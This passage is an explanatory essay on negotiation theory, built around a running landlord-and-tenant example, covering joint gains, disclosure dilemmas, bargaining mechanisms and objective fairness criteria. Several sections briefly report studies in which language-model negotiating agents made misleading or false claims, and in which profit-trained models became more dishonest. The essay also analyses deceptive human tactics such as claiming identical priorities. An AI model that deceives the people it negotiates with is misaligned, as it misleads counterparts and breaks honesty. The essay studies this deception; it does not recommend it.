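If people miss joint gains because they treat the other side as an enemy, caring about the other side should help. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000) tested this in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* by combining 28 studies. Negotiators who cared about both sides' results were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes than those who cared only about their own. These differences appeared when the negotiators were also reluctant to give way, or when the study hadn't established how reluctant they were, but not when their resistance to yielding was low.

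Suppose the landlord's agent is sympathetic to the tenant but has no firm target for the landlord. When the tenant complains that $2,000 is too much, the agent drops the rent to $1,950, and they happily sign a plain lease. An equally sympathetic agent who has promised the landlord a gain of at least $2,000 can't accept that lease, because it gains the landlord only $600. The agent has to ask what else the tenant could offer, which leads them to discuss upkeep. Here the agent's loyalty to the landlord also helps the tenant, because it stops the agent from settling too soon.

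Negotiators don't have to care about the other side to make a trade. *The impact of social value orientations on negotiator cognition and behavior* (1995) tested 133 Dutch undergraduates, some of whom tended to care about both sides, some about themselves, and some about beating the other person. The cooperative students demanded less and conceded more, but all three kinds tended to concede more on the issues that mattered less to them, which is the basic move in logrolling. A selfish agent can therefore find the lease trades. The cooperative students' smaller demands matter more when the parties divide the gain.

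### How often there is something to find

These experiments can't measure how common joint gains are, because researchers designed the tasks to contain them. The studies that Yao and colleagues combined all used simulations with integrative potential. These studies can measure how often people miss an available gain, but a real landlord and tenant may have nothing to trade.

Scholars disagree about how often negotiations offer joint gains. Bazerman says that only a small percentage are purely distributive, because business deals nearly always involve delivery, financing or service as well as price. Korobkin said in a talk that truly integrative deals are scarce.

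The law professor Gerald Wetlaufer made the fullest skeptical case in *The Limits of Integrative Bargaining* (1996). He went through the proposed sources of joint gain and argued that each works only under particular conditions, which hold less often than enthusiasts claim. Negotiating several issues produces joint gains only if the parties value them differently. If this tenant were bad with tools and would need $1,600 to take on the upkeep, shifting it to the tenant would produce no joint gain. Different forecasts help only if the parties are willing to bet on them, and a bet creates value only by their own estimates. In the shop sale, the buyer and seller each expect to gain $3,000, but once the year's sales are in, one will be $5,000 better off than without the bet and the other $5,000 worse off.

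Wetlaufer concluded from this that the case for behaving well has to rest partly on ethics. Some advocates of integrative bargaining had argued that self-interest gives a negotiator every reason to be honest and cooperative. He replied that joint gains are too uncommon, and openness too easy to exploit, for this to hold in general. His conclusion seems right for an agent with nothing to trade. If the tenant can't do repairs and has no use for a workshop, the landlord loses every dollar the agent takes off the rent to be fair.

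Indisputably's discussion of Korobkin's talk includes several replies to the skeptics. Its author agreed that there are few truly integrative deals, particularly when lawyers are negotiating, but said that students in his mediation clinic find some every semester. He also thought that Korobkin undervalued interests, because negotiators need to know why they are negotiating. One reader pointed out that people who assume there are no joint gains will find one only by accident, while those who look and fail can still haggle afterwards. But another reader, who directs a dispute resolution program, warned that integrative negotiations take up a disproportionate share of resources and produce unsatisfactory agreements, if any.

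Sebenius's objection to calling issues "distributive" or "integrative" also makes the frequency hard to measure. According to another Indisputably post, most American civil cases probably settle through offers and counteroffers that are almost entirely about money. There may have been nothing else to trade, or the lawyers may never have asked. The same post describes a simulated dispute over a dismissal, in which two lawyers politely traded offers that included payments over time and a temporary consulting job for the employee. If other lawyers had fought over a lump sum in the same dispute, an observer would have counted it as purely distributive, even though the consulting job could have been offered.

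In *Symposium Book Club*, a published conversation between two law professors, Lande and Gely raise Sebenius's view that creating and claiming value can't be separated, because how negotiators create value affects how they divide it. Gely still finds the distinction useful for union contracts. Lande, who studied how lawyers settle cases, doubts that any general pattern is well established. He describes a labor grievance in which the employee, the union and the company said little to one another about their interests and still reached a settlement that seemed to satisfy all three.

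An agent negotiating one lease can use a rough estimate to decide whether to look for trades. Suppose that looking takes each side about $100 worth of time, and that success would add $2,400 to the surplus, as the two lease trades do. The search is worth their combined $200 if the chance of success is better than one in twelve. Even if Korobkin is right that most negotiations offer no such gains, looking would still usually be worthwhile. But the tenant bears half the cost of the search and may not get much of the gain.

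### When the weaker side won't look

Chang and colleagues built an economic model of this difficulty. Two parties have a fallback arrangement and an alternative that might be better. In an integrative phase, they can spend time and money learning about the alternative together. In a distributive phase, they divide any surplus according to their bargaining power. Each party's willingness to investigate depends on its "negotiation affinity", which is its bargaining power multiplied by its negotiation ability (how little time and money it needs to take part in the search). Parties with equal affinities agree on how much to investigate, but if the affinities are far apart, the party with the lower one may refuse to investigate at all.

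The case of the Iraqi farmers, with invented numbers, illustrates the result. Evicting them is worth 400 to the oil company and nothing to the farmers. Letting them stay is worth 500 to the company and 100 to the farmers if farming doesn't interfere with the oil work, and nothing to either if it does. Both sides start out thinking that interference is as likely as not, so letting the farmers stay is worth 300 on average and eviction looks better. They would have to be more than two thirds sure that farming won't interfere before letting the farmers stay looked better. If the farmers can expect 40 percent of any surplus, both sides want to investigate. If the farmers can expect only 20 percent, investigating isn't worthwhile for them, and the company evicts them without anyone learning whether they could have stayed.

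More bargaining power can leave a party worse off. The company's payoff rises with its power up to a point, then falls as the farmers lose their reason to take part. A better fallback can have a similar effect. When Chang and colleagues raised the value of eviction to the company from 400 to 460, the farmers stopped investigating, even though their own payoffs hadn't changed, because a joint solution was now less likely to beat eviction.

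In the lease, suppose the search for trades has a one in four chance of success, so that it is worth $600 on average, and costs each side $100. A tenant who expects less than a sixth of the gain won't take part. If the landlord is known to take 90 percent, the tenant expects $60 for $100 of effort and stays out, so the landlord gets nothing extra. If the landlord takes 80 percent, the tenant expects $120 and takes part, and the landlord comes out $380 ahead on average. An even split would leave the landlord only $200 ahead, so self-interest gives the landlord a reason to leave the tenant a little more than a sixth of the gain, but not more than that.

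The model assumes that both parties see everything they discover, so neither can hide a preference or exaggerate a cost. It also has them search for joint gains before they haggle. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that negotiators rarely return to that search once they have started on the price, so an agent should probably raise the upkeep and the workshop before the rent.

A landlord with an overwhelming advantage might do better to settle the rent first. Chang and colleagues also examined negotiations in which no money can change hands, and found that both sides can gain when power is very lopsided. If the landlord who usually takes 90 percent fixes the rent at $2,000 and won't reopen it, the two trades would be worth $1,300 to the tenant and $1,100 to the landlord. With one chance in four of finding them, both have good reason to spend $100 looking. Fixing the rent would be a mistake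 for a landlord who could take 80 percent without discouraging the tenant from looking. It also rules out some good trades. If the workshop proved impossible, for example, the landlord could no longer lower the rent to pay the tenant for the upkeep.

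## Sharing information without losing the surplus

An agent who raises the upkeep and the workshop before the rent still has to decide how much to say about them. The tenant will offer to do the repairs only after learning that the landlord finds them a nuisance, and the agent can offer a workshop only after learning that the tenant wants one. But from each disclosure, the other side can also infer what the landlord or tenant would give up to get that term. Lax and Sebenius devoted a chapter of *The Manager as Negotiator* to this problem, which they named the negotiator's dilemma. Parties create value by being open about what they want, but the more open side makes it easier for the other to claim that value.

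### How one side can keep the whole gain

Suppose the tenant honestly tells the agent that a workshop at home would be worth $1,600 a year and that the upkeep would be about $300 of bother. The agent replies that the landlord puts the same values on them, only $300 for the upkeep and $1,600 for the wear and worry of a workshop. On those figures the two trades would cost the landlord a net $1,300 a year, so the agent asks for another $108 a month to cover it, and they sign at about $2,108.

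| | Landlord's gain | Tenant's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lease at $2,000 | $1,200 | $600 |
| Both trades, rent still $2,000 | $2,300 | $1,900 |
| Both trades, only the tenant was open: $2,108 | $3,600 | $600 |
| Both trades, only the agent was open: $1,908 | $1,200 | $3,000 |

The trades added $2,400 to the surplus, and the landlord gets all of it. The lease at $2,108 is still a Pareto improvement on the plain lease at $2,000, so an agent who had promised only to leave the tenant no worse off would have kept that promise. The tenant may even think the agent was considerate, since the extra rent seems only to cover the landlord's costs.

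In the last row, the same thing happens to the landlord, so loyalty as well as greed gives an agent a reason to be careful about disclosure.

### What negotiators do with the other side's preferences

Negotiators can exploit information even on compatible issues, where both sides want the same outcome. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, ran a laboratory simulation that included one. A negotiator who noticed the shared preference could pretend to want the opposite outcome, then "concede" in return for something else. Participants did this in 28 percent of their negotiations, and it got them favorable results. On the lease, suppose the landlord wants the tenant to move in on the first, and the landlord's agent learns that the tenant needs that date too. The agent could claim that the landlord prefers the fifteenth, then agree to the first for another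 $20 a month.

Some participants lied outright about what they wanted. Others stayed silent when the other side offered them the outcome they preferred. This deception was more common among negotiators who cared only about their own results, and less common when both sides realized they wanted the same outcome.

In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) worked out how a negotiator could lie most profitably while still seeming fair. In a common type of negotiation, they found, the best lie is to claim the same priorities as the other side, as the agent did in the lease. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every fruit at $5, while she values apples at $10 and doesn't want the oranges. If both are honest, he can take the oranges and one apple, she can take two apples, and each gets $20 in value. If she claims to like all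 the fruit equally, giving her the apples and him the oranges seems fair, but she gets $30 and he gets $15. The fixed-sum error makes the lie easy to believe.

They tested the lie on 75 people recruited online, each of whom read a negotiation over fruit and judged the same final offer. When the other party had claimed identical preferences, 88 percent accepted the offer, compared with 58 percent when it had described its preferences honestly and 56 percent when it had revealed nothing. Respondents also rated the liar's offer as fairer than the honest party's, at 3.73 against 2.81 on a five-point scale, and trusted the two about equally. But the honest party's disclosure let respondents see that the offer was lopsided. The experiment therefore shows that lying can hide an unfair division, not that an honest negotiator with a fair offer would do badly.

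Evidence is mixed on whether sharing information hurts the negotiator who does it. *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999) reports two experiments on the choice between revealing priorities, which can make a deal more efficient, and hiding them from someone who might exploit them. Revealing preferences hurt the negotiators who did it. Experienced negotiators also did far better than naive ones, especially when the issues were distributive and the incentives large. But *Information exchange in negotiation* (Thompson, 1991) found that people who provided information earned no less than their opponents, and that joint results improved even when only one of the pair provided or asked for it.

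These results probably differ partly because different kinds of people received the information. The experiment in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* paired negotiators who cared about both sides' results with negotiators who cared only about their own. When the cooperative negotiators knew what sort of person they faced, the mixed pairs did as well as pairs of cooperators. When only the selfish negotiators knew, the pairs did as badly as two selfish people, and the selfish negotiator earned more than the cooperative one. A tenant dealing with an experienced letting agent is probably closer to the cooperators in that second case than to Thompson's volunteers.

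Knowing the other side's limit doesn't always help, however. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over groceries for up to six rounds. One side knew both parties' reservation values, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. In all five models tested, the less informed side got more of the surplus, between 58 and 70 percent. The informed side made misleading claims but gave ground toward the other side's extreme opening offers. Models trained to maximize profit got better deals and became more dishonest, so a candid tenant may be unwise to rely on an informed opponent giving ground.

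### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that bargaining rules generally can't make honesty serve both sides' interests without losing some good deals. Their theorem concerns one seller and one buyer bargaining over one object for money. Each party knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The two values are independent and their ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be possible. Both parties are risk-neutral and pursue their own gain, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure produces a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

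This is because each side must do at least as well by being honest as by lying. A landlord who would accept $1,900 can claim to need $2,000, so a procedure that draws out the true figure must leave the landlord at least as well off as that claim would. The same goes for the tenant. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked through a case in which the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Making every worthwhile sale happen there would take an outside subsidy averaging at least 1/6, as much as the average gain from those sales. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and it secures about 84 percent of the possible gain.

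In one simple procedure that does this well, both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose each side of the plain lease thinks the other's limit could be anything from $1,800 to $2,200. If both bid as the theory predicts, a landlord who would accept $1,900 asks for about $1,967, a tenant who would pay $2,050 offers $2,000, and they sign at about $1,983. A tenant who would pay no more than $1,980 would offer only about $1,953, so there would be no lease, even though any rent from $1,900 to $1,980 would have suited both. Together they would lose $960 over the year.

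The theorem doesn't apply when both sides know that a deal is possible. If everyone knows that the landlord would take $1,900 and the tenant would pay $2,050, a rule setting the rent at $1,975 always produces a lease, and nobody has to reveal anything. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that even under uncertainty, a fixed price can preserve at least half of the gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The theorem also assumes that people lie when it benefits them. Two negotiators who tell the truth because they think they should can do better than any procedure designed for such people, though each then depends on the other's honesty.

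Negotiations over several terms are harder to summarize. According to Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, people with private preferences will reveal them honestly only if the procedure gives up some efficiency, even when nobody is competing for a larger share. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, found that whether trade in two distinct assets can be fully efficient depends on who owns them. If two patents are worth more together, no procedure is fully efficient when one firm owns both, but full efficiency can be possible when each firm owns one, because each wants to complete the pair.

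*Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) studies negotiators who know how much the best deal is worth in total but not which terms produce it. Its theory and laboratory experiments show that these negotiators can reach efficient deals if they bargain over whole packages, but not if they settle each item separately. If both sides know that the best lease is worth $4,200 to them together, the landlord can let the tenant choose any terms that leave the landlord $2,100 better off. The tenant will then choose both trades without having to say what the workshop is worth, as with the agent's three simultaneous offers.

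Real landlords and tenants seldom know the total surplus. If the landlord overestimates it, the offer may leave the tenant too little to make signing worthwhile. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) found that laboratory bargainers often agreed on the efficient set of issues without knowing everything about them, if they could make offers on bundles. More information raised the rate of agreement when the surplus was small, but it could also backfire by making people take more risks.

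### Project Deal

The tenant who signs at $2,108 may never discover what happened. *Project Deal* (2026) offers some evidence on whether people notice when they have done badly. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had Claude interview 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee got $100 to spend and an AI agent with instructions drawn from the interview. For a week the agents posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack messaging system, closing deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

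Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, without carrying out their deals. In two of the four versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model, instead. Each p-value below is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the choice of model had no effect.

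| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 1–7 scale | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so having an Opus agent was worth roughly a fifth of a typical item's price to either side. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

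Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, though with so few people the test could have missed a moderate preference. Participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, without knowing which model had represented them, and those who did worse mostly didn't notice. Lawyers who judge their effectiveness by whether the client seems satisfied, as Hutcheson's interviewees did, would have little chance of noticing a worse deal either.

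Telling the agents to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for that. By contrast, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra found that results in an experimental marketplace varied substantially with who had written an agent's instructions. Anthropic acknowledges the tension between the two findings. Its own sample was small and made up of staff volunteers.

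Most of Project Deal was haggling over the price of single items, so it is more relevant to claiming value than to creating it. The extra deals Opus completed may have created some value, but Anthropic didn't measure what the goods were worth to the people who traded them. It also didn't vary what the agents knew about each other, so the price differences show the effect of a stronger negotiator, which could add to or offset the effect of better information.

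### Safeguards and what they cost

A negotiator can disclose a little at a time and continue only if the other side reciprocates. The agent might mention that arranging repairs is a nuisance and wait for the tenant to reveal something comparable before saying more. If the tenant says nothing, the agent has given away little. The main drawback is that this takes time. In the model in *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations* (Bac, 2001), negotiators who can make misleading offers to claim value may reach an early impasse, and efforts to create value intensify toward the deadline. A tenant who needs to move in by the end of the week may run out of time before the workshop comes up.

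Reciprocity also fails against someone who answers every disclosure with "me too". Gratch and colleagues suggest responding by offering the reverse deal. If the landlord really valued the upkeep and the workshop as the tenant does, the plain lease at $2,000 would suit the landlord as well as both trades at $2,108, so the tenant can propose going back to it. An honest agent wouldn't object, but an agent who had lied would give up $2,400 of the landlord's money by accepting. The tenant risks nothing, because either lease is worth $600 to the tenant. For compatible issues, such as the start date, both sides can write down what they want before either speaks.

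Another safeguard is to disclose priorities but not reservation values or exact figures. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten language models, pairing two copies of the same model to swap goods in 90 simulated markets. Some pairs knew only which good the other side valued more, while others knew exactly how much it valued each. With exact values, the gains of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol fell from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum, and the model made more counteroffers that raised its own gain while shrinking the total. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5's gains rose from 72 to 86 percent. Exact figures seem to help a negotiator who would otherwise miss the trade, but give one who can already find it more information to use in claiming a larger share.

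Disclosing both limits also had uneven effects when the models bargained over a single price. Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. Telling both sides the exact limits, instead of only whether a deal was possible, raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut that of xAI's Grok 4.7 from 0.71 to 0.17. People may behave differently from these models, but a tenant who doesn't know what sort of negotiator the other side is has good reason to share only a ranking.

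A ranking can leave out information the parties need. If the workshop would cost the landlord $1,700, knowing that it is the tenant's first priority wouldn't reveal that the trade loses money. An agent can also reveal a limit without mentioning it. One who lowers the rent by $100, then $40, then $10 has shown roughly where the landlord's floor is. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) proposed adding controlled randomness to an automated agent's offers. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, this made an observer 43 to 50 percent less accurate at inferring private limits, while the success rate and the value of the deals stayed above 90 percent.

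The parties can also make a term depend on facts that will come out later. If the agent says that a workshop will cause $1,600 of damage, the tenant can offer to pay for whatever damage an inspector finds at the end of the year instead of paying another $108 a month. If the bill came to $400, with both trades and a rent of $2,000, the tenant would gain $1,500 and the landlord $2,700. An agent who believed the $1,600 figure should be willing to accept, so a refusal would be evidence that the agent doesn't. But someone has to pay the inspector, the tenant takes on the risk of a large bill, and an inspection can't put a dollar value on the landlord's worry. Some claims are easier to check in advance. For example, last year's repair bills would show what the upkeep costs.

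Finally, both sides can give their figures in confidence to a neutral, who proposes terms without passing the figures on. With honest figures, a neutral who divided the $4,200 evenly would propose both trades at a rent of about $1,983, and each side would gain $2,100. The agent would never learn what the workshop was worth to the tenant. But if the agent told the neutral that the upkeep was worth $500 to the landlord instead of $1,500, the neutral would propose about $2,025, and the landlord would gain $2,600 and the tenant $1,600. A larger lie could fail. If the agent reported the figures from the earlier bluff, $300 for the upkeep and $1,600 for the workshop, the trades would look worthless and the neutral would drop them.

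Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this weakness is general. A broker who collects confidential reports can reproduce the result of any bargaining game, but can't do better than the best of those games without putting in money. They also showed how a broker could set the rules to maximize the broker's own profit, so parties who use a neutral, whether a human mediator or an AI system, have to trust it to set the rules fairly as well as to keep their secrets.

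## Dividing the gain by objective criteria

After agreeing on both trades, the agent and the tenant still have to settle the rent, which could be anywhere from about $1,808 to $2,158. Fisher and Ury argued in *Getting to Yes* that negotiators can settle even this part without haggling, by finding a standard that neither side controls and accepting the figure it gives.

### The four rules of principled negotiation

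Fisher and Ury offered their method, principled negotiation, as a replacement for positional bargaining. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010), a casebook chapter for law students, lists its four rules. The first is to separate the people from the problem. If the tenant is angry because the agent missed an appointment, the agent should apologize rather than lower the rent. The second is to focus on interests and the third is to invent options for mutual gain, which is how the agent and the tenant found the two trades.

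The fourth rule, to insist on objective criteria, applies to whatever the parties still disagree about. The casebook's example is an insurance claim for a wrecked car, where each dollar the company pays is a dollar it loses. The company and the owner could agree to use the "blue book" price, from a published guide to used-car values.

Fisher and Ury broke the fourth rule into steps. The agent begins by telling the tenant that they both want a fair rent and asking how they could work out together what that is. *Principled Negotiation*, a guide from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, suggests market value, industry benchmarks, expert opinion, legal standards and professional norms as criteria, and advises the parties to agree in advance on which will apply.

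The agent also asks how the other side arrived at any number it proposes, such as an offer of $1,950 from the tenant. In the handbook's car insurance story, the owner keeps asking the adjuster how the company got its number and learns that it relied on an advertisement for a similar car with far more miles on it. The owner can then argue about mileage, which is easier to settle than a dispute over who will give in.

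The landlord's agent should be open to reason but never yield to pressure. If the tenant finds three similar flats nearby at $1,950, the agent should reconsider. If the tenant threatens to post a bad review, the agent should ask what that has to do with the rent. The same rule applies to the agent's own arguments, so "we can afford to wait and you can't" doesn't count as a reason for $2,150.

Where no standard fits, the parties can use a fair procedure. Two heirs can divide furniture by having one make two piles and the other choose between them. Other procedures include taking turns, drawing lots and letting someone else decide. If the agent and the tenant were stuck at $2,100 and $1,950, they could toss a coin. On average this would give the landlord $2,600 and the tenant $1,600, the same as meeting halfway at $2,025.

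### Why a standard might satisfy both duties

Objective standards help an agent serve the landlord. An agent who gives way only to evidence shows the tenant that shouting doesn't work, and so avoids encouraging more of it. The agent can also explain the result to the landlord, who will probably find "similar flats let at this price" more convincing than "the tenant wouldn't go any higher". And the agent can argue from comparable rents without disclosing what the landlord would accept.

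*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) shows how much a user can lose when an agent discloses their limit. The benchmark tests AI agents that bargain with institutions for a user. One simple rule-based agent shared non-sensitive evidence, never revealed its user's limit, and asked the user before accepting borderline offers. Its deals scored 0.70 on average, on a scale where a deal exactly at the user's limit scores 0. When the same agent also stated the limit in one added sentence, every deal landed exactly at the limit. The simulated opponent took full advantage of the disclosure, which a human landlord might not do. The developers also wrote the original agent knowing how the scenarios worked, so its score is an upper reference point, not a forecast.

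Standards also help the counterpart, because a reason that supports a rent has to hold for both sides. Fisher and Ury proposed testing a standard by asking whether the party proposing it would accept it in the opposite role. If a letting agency insists that a clause is normal, the tenant can ask whether the agency agrees to the same clause when it rents its own offices.

A good standard can persuade both sides to change their positions. Fisher and Ury's best example comes from the negotiations over the Law of the Sea treaty. India proposed that mining companies pay an initial fee of $60 million for each site on the deep seabed, and the United States opposed any initial fee. Both came to trust an economic model of seabed mining built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model indicated that a fee as large as India's, due years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost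 impossible, but that companies could afford a smaller one. Both delegations changed their positions.

Following a standard can still cost money for a landlord who wants the highest obtainable rent. At $1,950, the landlord gains $1,700, which is $2,500 less than at the tenant's limit. An agent who intends to accept whatever rent the evidence supports should tell such a landlord beforehand.

### Several defensible rents

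Suppose the agent and the tenant both look for comparable rents. The tenant finds that people in the same building pay $1,950 on average, and that many of them have lived there for several years. The agent finds that similar flats rented in the past three months went for $2,100 on average. Both figures are correct, and both are market rents in an ordinary sense.

| Standard, with both trades | Monthly rent | Landlord's gain | Tenant's gain |
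|---|---|---|---|
| What neighbors pay | $1,950 | $1,700 | $2,500 |
| Equal gains | about $1,983 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Halfway between the two market figures | $2,025 | $2,600 | $1,600 |
| Recent lettings | $2,100 | $3,500 | $700 |

The search has narrowed the range from $350 a month to $150. The agent can no longer credibly defend $2,150, nor the tenant $1,850. But the remaining $150 a month is $1,800 a year, as much as the entire surplus in the plain lease.

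The parties can calculate the equal-gains rent of $1,983 only from each other's reservation values, which they have good reason to hide or misstate. An equal split also favors whichever side has the better alternative. If the tenant had worse options and would pay up to $2,150 for the plain lease instead of $2,050, the equal-gains rent would rise by $50 a month, while comparable rents would stay the same. That is a reason to think market rents are fairer to a tenant in a weak position, but the market rent can also fall outside the range both sides would accept. The tenant would never have paid $2,100 for the plain lease, so if the parties had adopted recent lettings as their standard before finding the trades, they would not have reached a deal.

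The comparables also need adjusting, because in most of those flats the landlord does the repairs and there is no workshop. One principle is that each side should pay the other what a concession costs to make. The tenant then gets $25 a month off for doing the upkeep and pays about $33 more for the workshop, so the rent rises by about $8. Another principle is that each side should pay what a concession is worth to the side receiving it. The tenant then gets $125 off and pays about $133 more, so the rent again rises by about $8. The two principles give the same result because each trade adds the same $1,200 a year to the surplus.

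The agent could do much better for the landlord by mixing the principles. Paying the tenant only the cost of the upkeep, while charging the full worth of the workshop, raises the rent by about $108. The tenant could do the reverse and ask for about $92 off. Each term of these proposals sounds reasonable alone, but neither side could justify its proposal as a whole. The agent, for example, would have to explain why the landlord deserves payment by worth and the tenant only by cost. So standards can limit what a party can decently claim even when they don't settle the number, provided that both sides know roughly what the concessions cost and are worth.

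### White, Luban and Raiffa against the fourth rule

James White, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thought the book avoided the hard part of bargaining. In his 1984 review, much of which Folberg and colleagues reprint, he accepted that too many negotiators miss joint gains. But he thought a typical negotiation moves from changes that help both sides to changes that help one at the other's expense, and that this last stage is the most demanding. He complained that the book does not cover how first offers and the pace of concessions affect the result, and that it seems to assume a clever negotiator can turn any negotiation into problem solving.

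White was harshest about objective criteria. He wrote that every able negotiator has a rationale for every demand, and that what Fisher and Ury call criteria are usually "persuasive rationalizations". His example was a million-dollar personal injury suit, where a skilled plaintiff's lawyer can make a guess about something unmeasurable look like a calculation. In his view, the agent who wants $2,100 will look for recent lettings, the tenant who wants $1,950 will ask the neighbors, and they will haggle over the difference.

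Part of Fisher's published reply was that White was describing how people negotiate, while Fisher was advising them on how to do it better. He also argued that even when the parties' interests conflict over a sum of money, they share an interest in settling it quickly and amicably. Deciding who gets the last dollar is therefore a problem they can work on together. Hard bargaining over positions is only one way to do it, and in his judgment not the best.

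The lease supports Fisher's point about the value of a good process. The agent and the tenant disagree over $1,800 a year, and if that disagreement ended the talks they would lose $4,200 between them. But even if they agree to look for a standard, Fisher's reply doesn't explain how they should choose between the neighbors' rents and the recent lettings. White's objection is strongest for things nobody buys and sells, such as pain after an accident. It is weaker for flats, because a tenant can check a claim about local rents in an evening. A negotiator whose rationalization has to survive checking has less room to overreach than one who simply makes a demand.

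Fisher and Ury admitted that the parties will usually find more than one objective criterion, and told them to think through how each applies. In *Bargaining and Compromise*, a review of the negotiation literature, the legal philosopher Luban (1985) pointed out that people who do this will naturally reject the criteria under which they gain little. The negotiation may then stall over which criteria to use, unless there are further criteria for choosing among them. He concluded that the method seems to presuppose that the parties already share a normative framework.

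Luban found mixed evidence on whether people share norms they can use to settle disputes. A well-known article held that disputants generally settle by appeal to norms, but he thought it relied on a shaky reading of a single African tribal dispute. The historian Jerold Auerbach had argued that attempts to transplant tribal dispute resolution to American inner cities failed because people there lacked shared norms. A study of lawyers and law students suggested that their legal arguments were a stylized debate with little effect on the terms. Some studies of malpractice and injury claims found that opposing sides usually agreed about what a case was worth, though others found enormous disparities. The agreement found in some of these studies counts against White in the kind of case he discussed.

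Two parties can sometimes stop Luban's regress by agreeing on more general principles. The agent and the tenant might accept that newer comparables are better than older ones, and that flats in the same building are better comparables than flats a mile away. These principles are hard to deny, but here the first favors the landlord and the second favors the tenant. The parties may have to compromise by averaging the two figures, but a compromise between $1,950 and $2,100 is much less arbitrary than one between two opening bluffs.

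Standards can also rest on different ideas of fairness. In an example Luban discusses, Rich and Poor can have $1,000 if they agree on how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away, and Poor, who needs the money, accepts. The division might leave them equally satisfied, if $100 means as much to Poor as $900 does to Rich. By the standard of equality, each should have received $500, and by the standard of need, Poor should have received far more than Rich. More facts won't settle which standard is right. A market rent has the same limitation, because it doesn't depend on the will of this landlord and this tenant but does depend on how much money tenants in the area have.

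Negotiators can also appeal to fairness as a tactic. Luban notes that Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist whose work he groups with Fisher and Ury's, called the use of fairness arguments a "tactical trick". Bargaining by language models already calls for the same caution. Erdogan and colleagues print a conversation in which one GPT-5.1 agent challenges another's claim that a trade is fair. In another, which includes a false claim about costs, Claude Sonnet 5 as the seller turns down a price that would have given it six times the buyer's gain, and the two make no trade. They conclude that bargaining well includes checking the other side's claims and correcting the false ones.

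The agent's argument can be correct even if it is a tactic, so the tenant's best response is to check the agent's comparables rather than dismiss them. The landlord's agent will probably present the recent lettings and omit the neighbors' rents. The omission does little damage to a tenant who has done the research or has a capable agent. A tenant who has neither may mistake $2,100 for the only market rent and pay $1,800 a year more than one who knew to ask the neighbors.

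### Sincere disagreement about what is fair

White and Raiffa describe people who choose standards strategically. Experiments suggest that people favor their own side even when they try to be fair. Luban reports Raiffa's finding that parties valued their own cases too favorably even after he told them to be disinterested.

The best-known experiment is in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995). Pairs of participants read the file of a real lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, in which the injured plaintiff wanted $100,000. Each participant privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to settle. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to settle, the judge's award applied.

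In half the pairs, participants learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the file. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,600 more than the defendants', and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. In the other half, participants learned their roles after reading the same file. The gap in their guesses was about $6,900, and only 6 percent of the pairs failed to settle. Both groups had the same facts and incentives, so the results probably differed because people who know their side read the evidence in its favor. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, with largely similar results.

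The same bias appears in other settings. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Participants' ideas of a fair outcome favored themselves, and strikes tended to last longer when the two sides' biases were larger.

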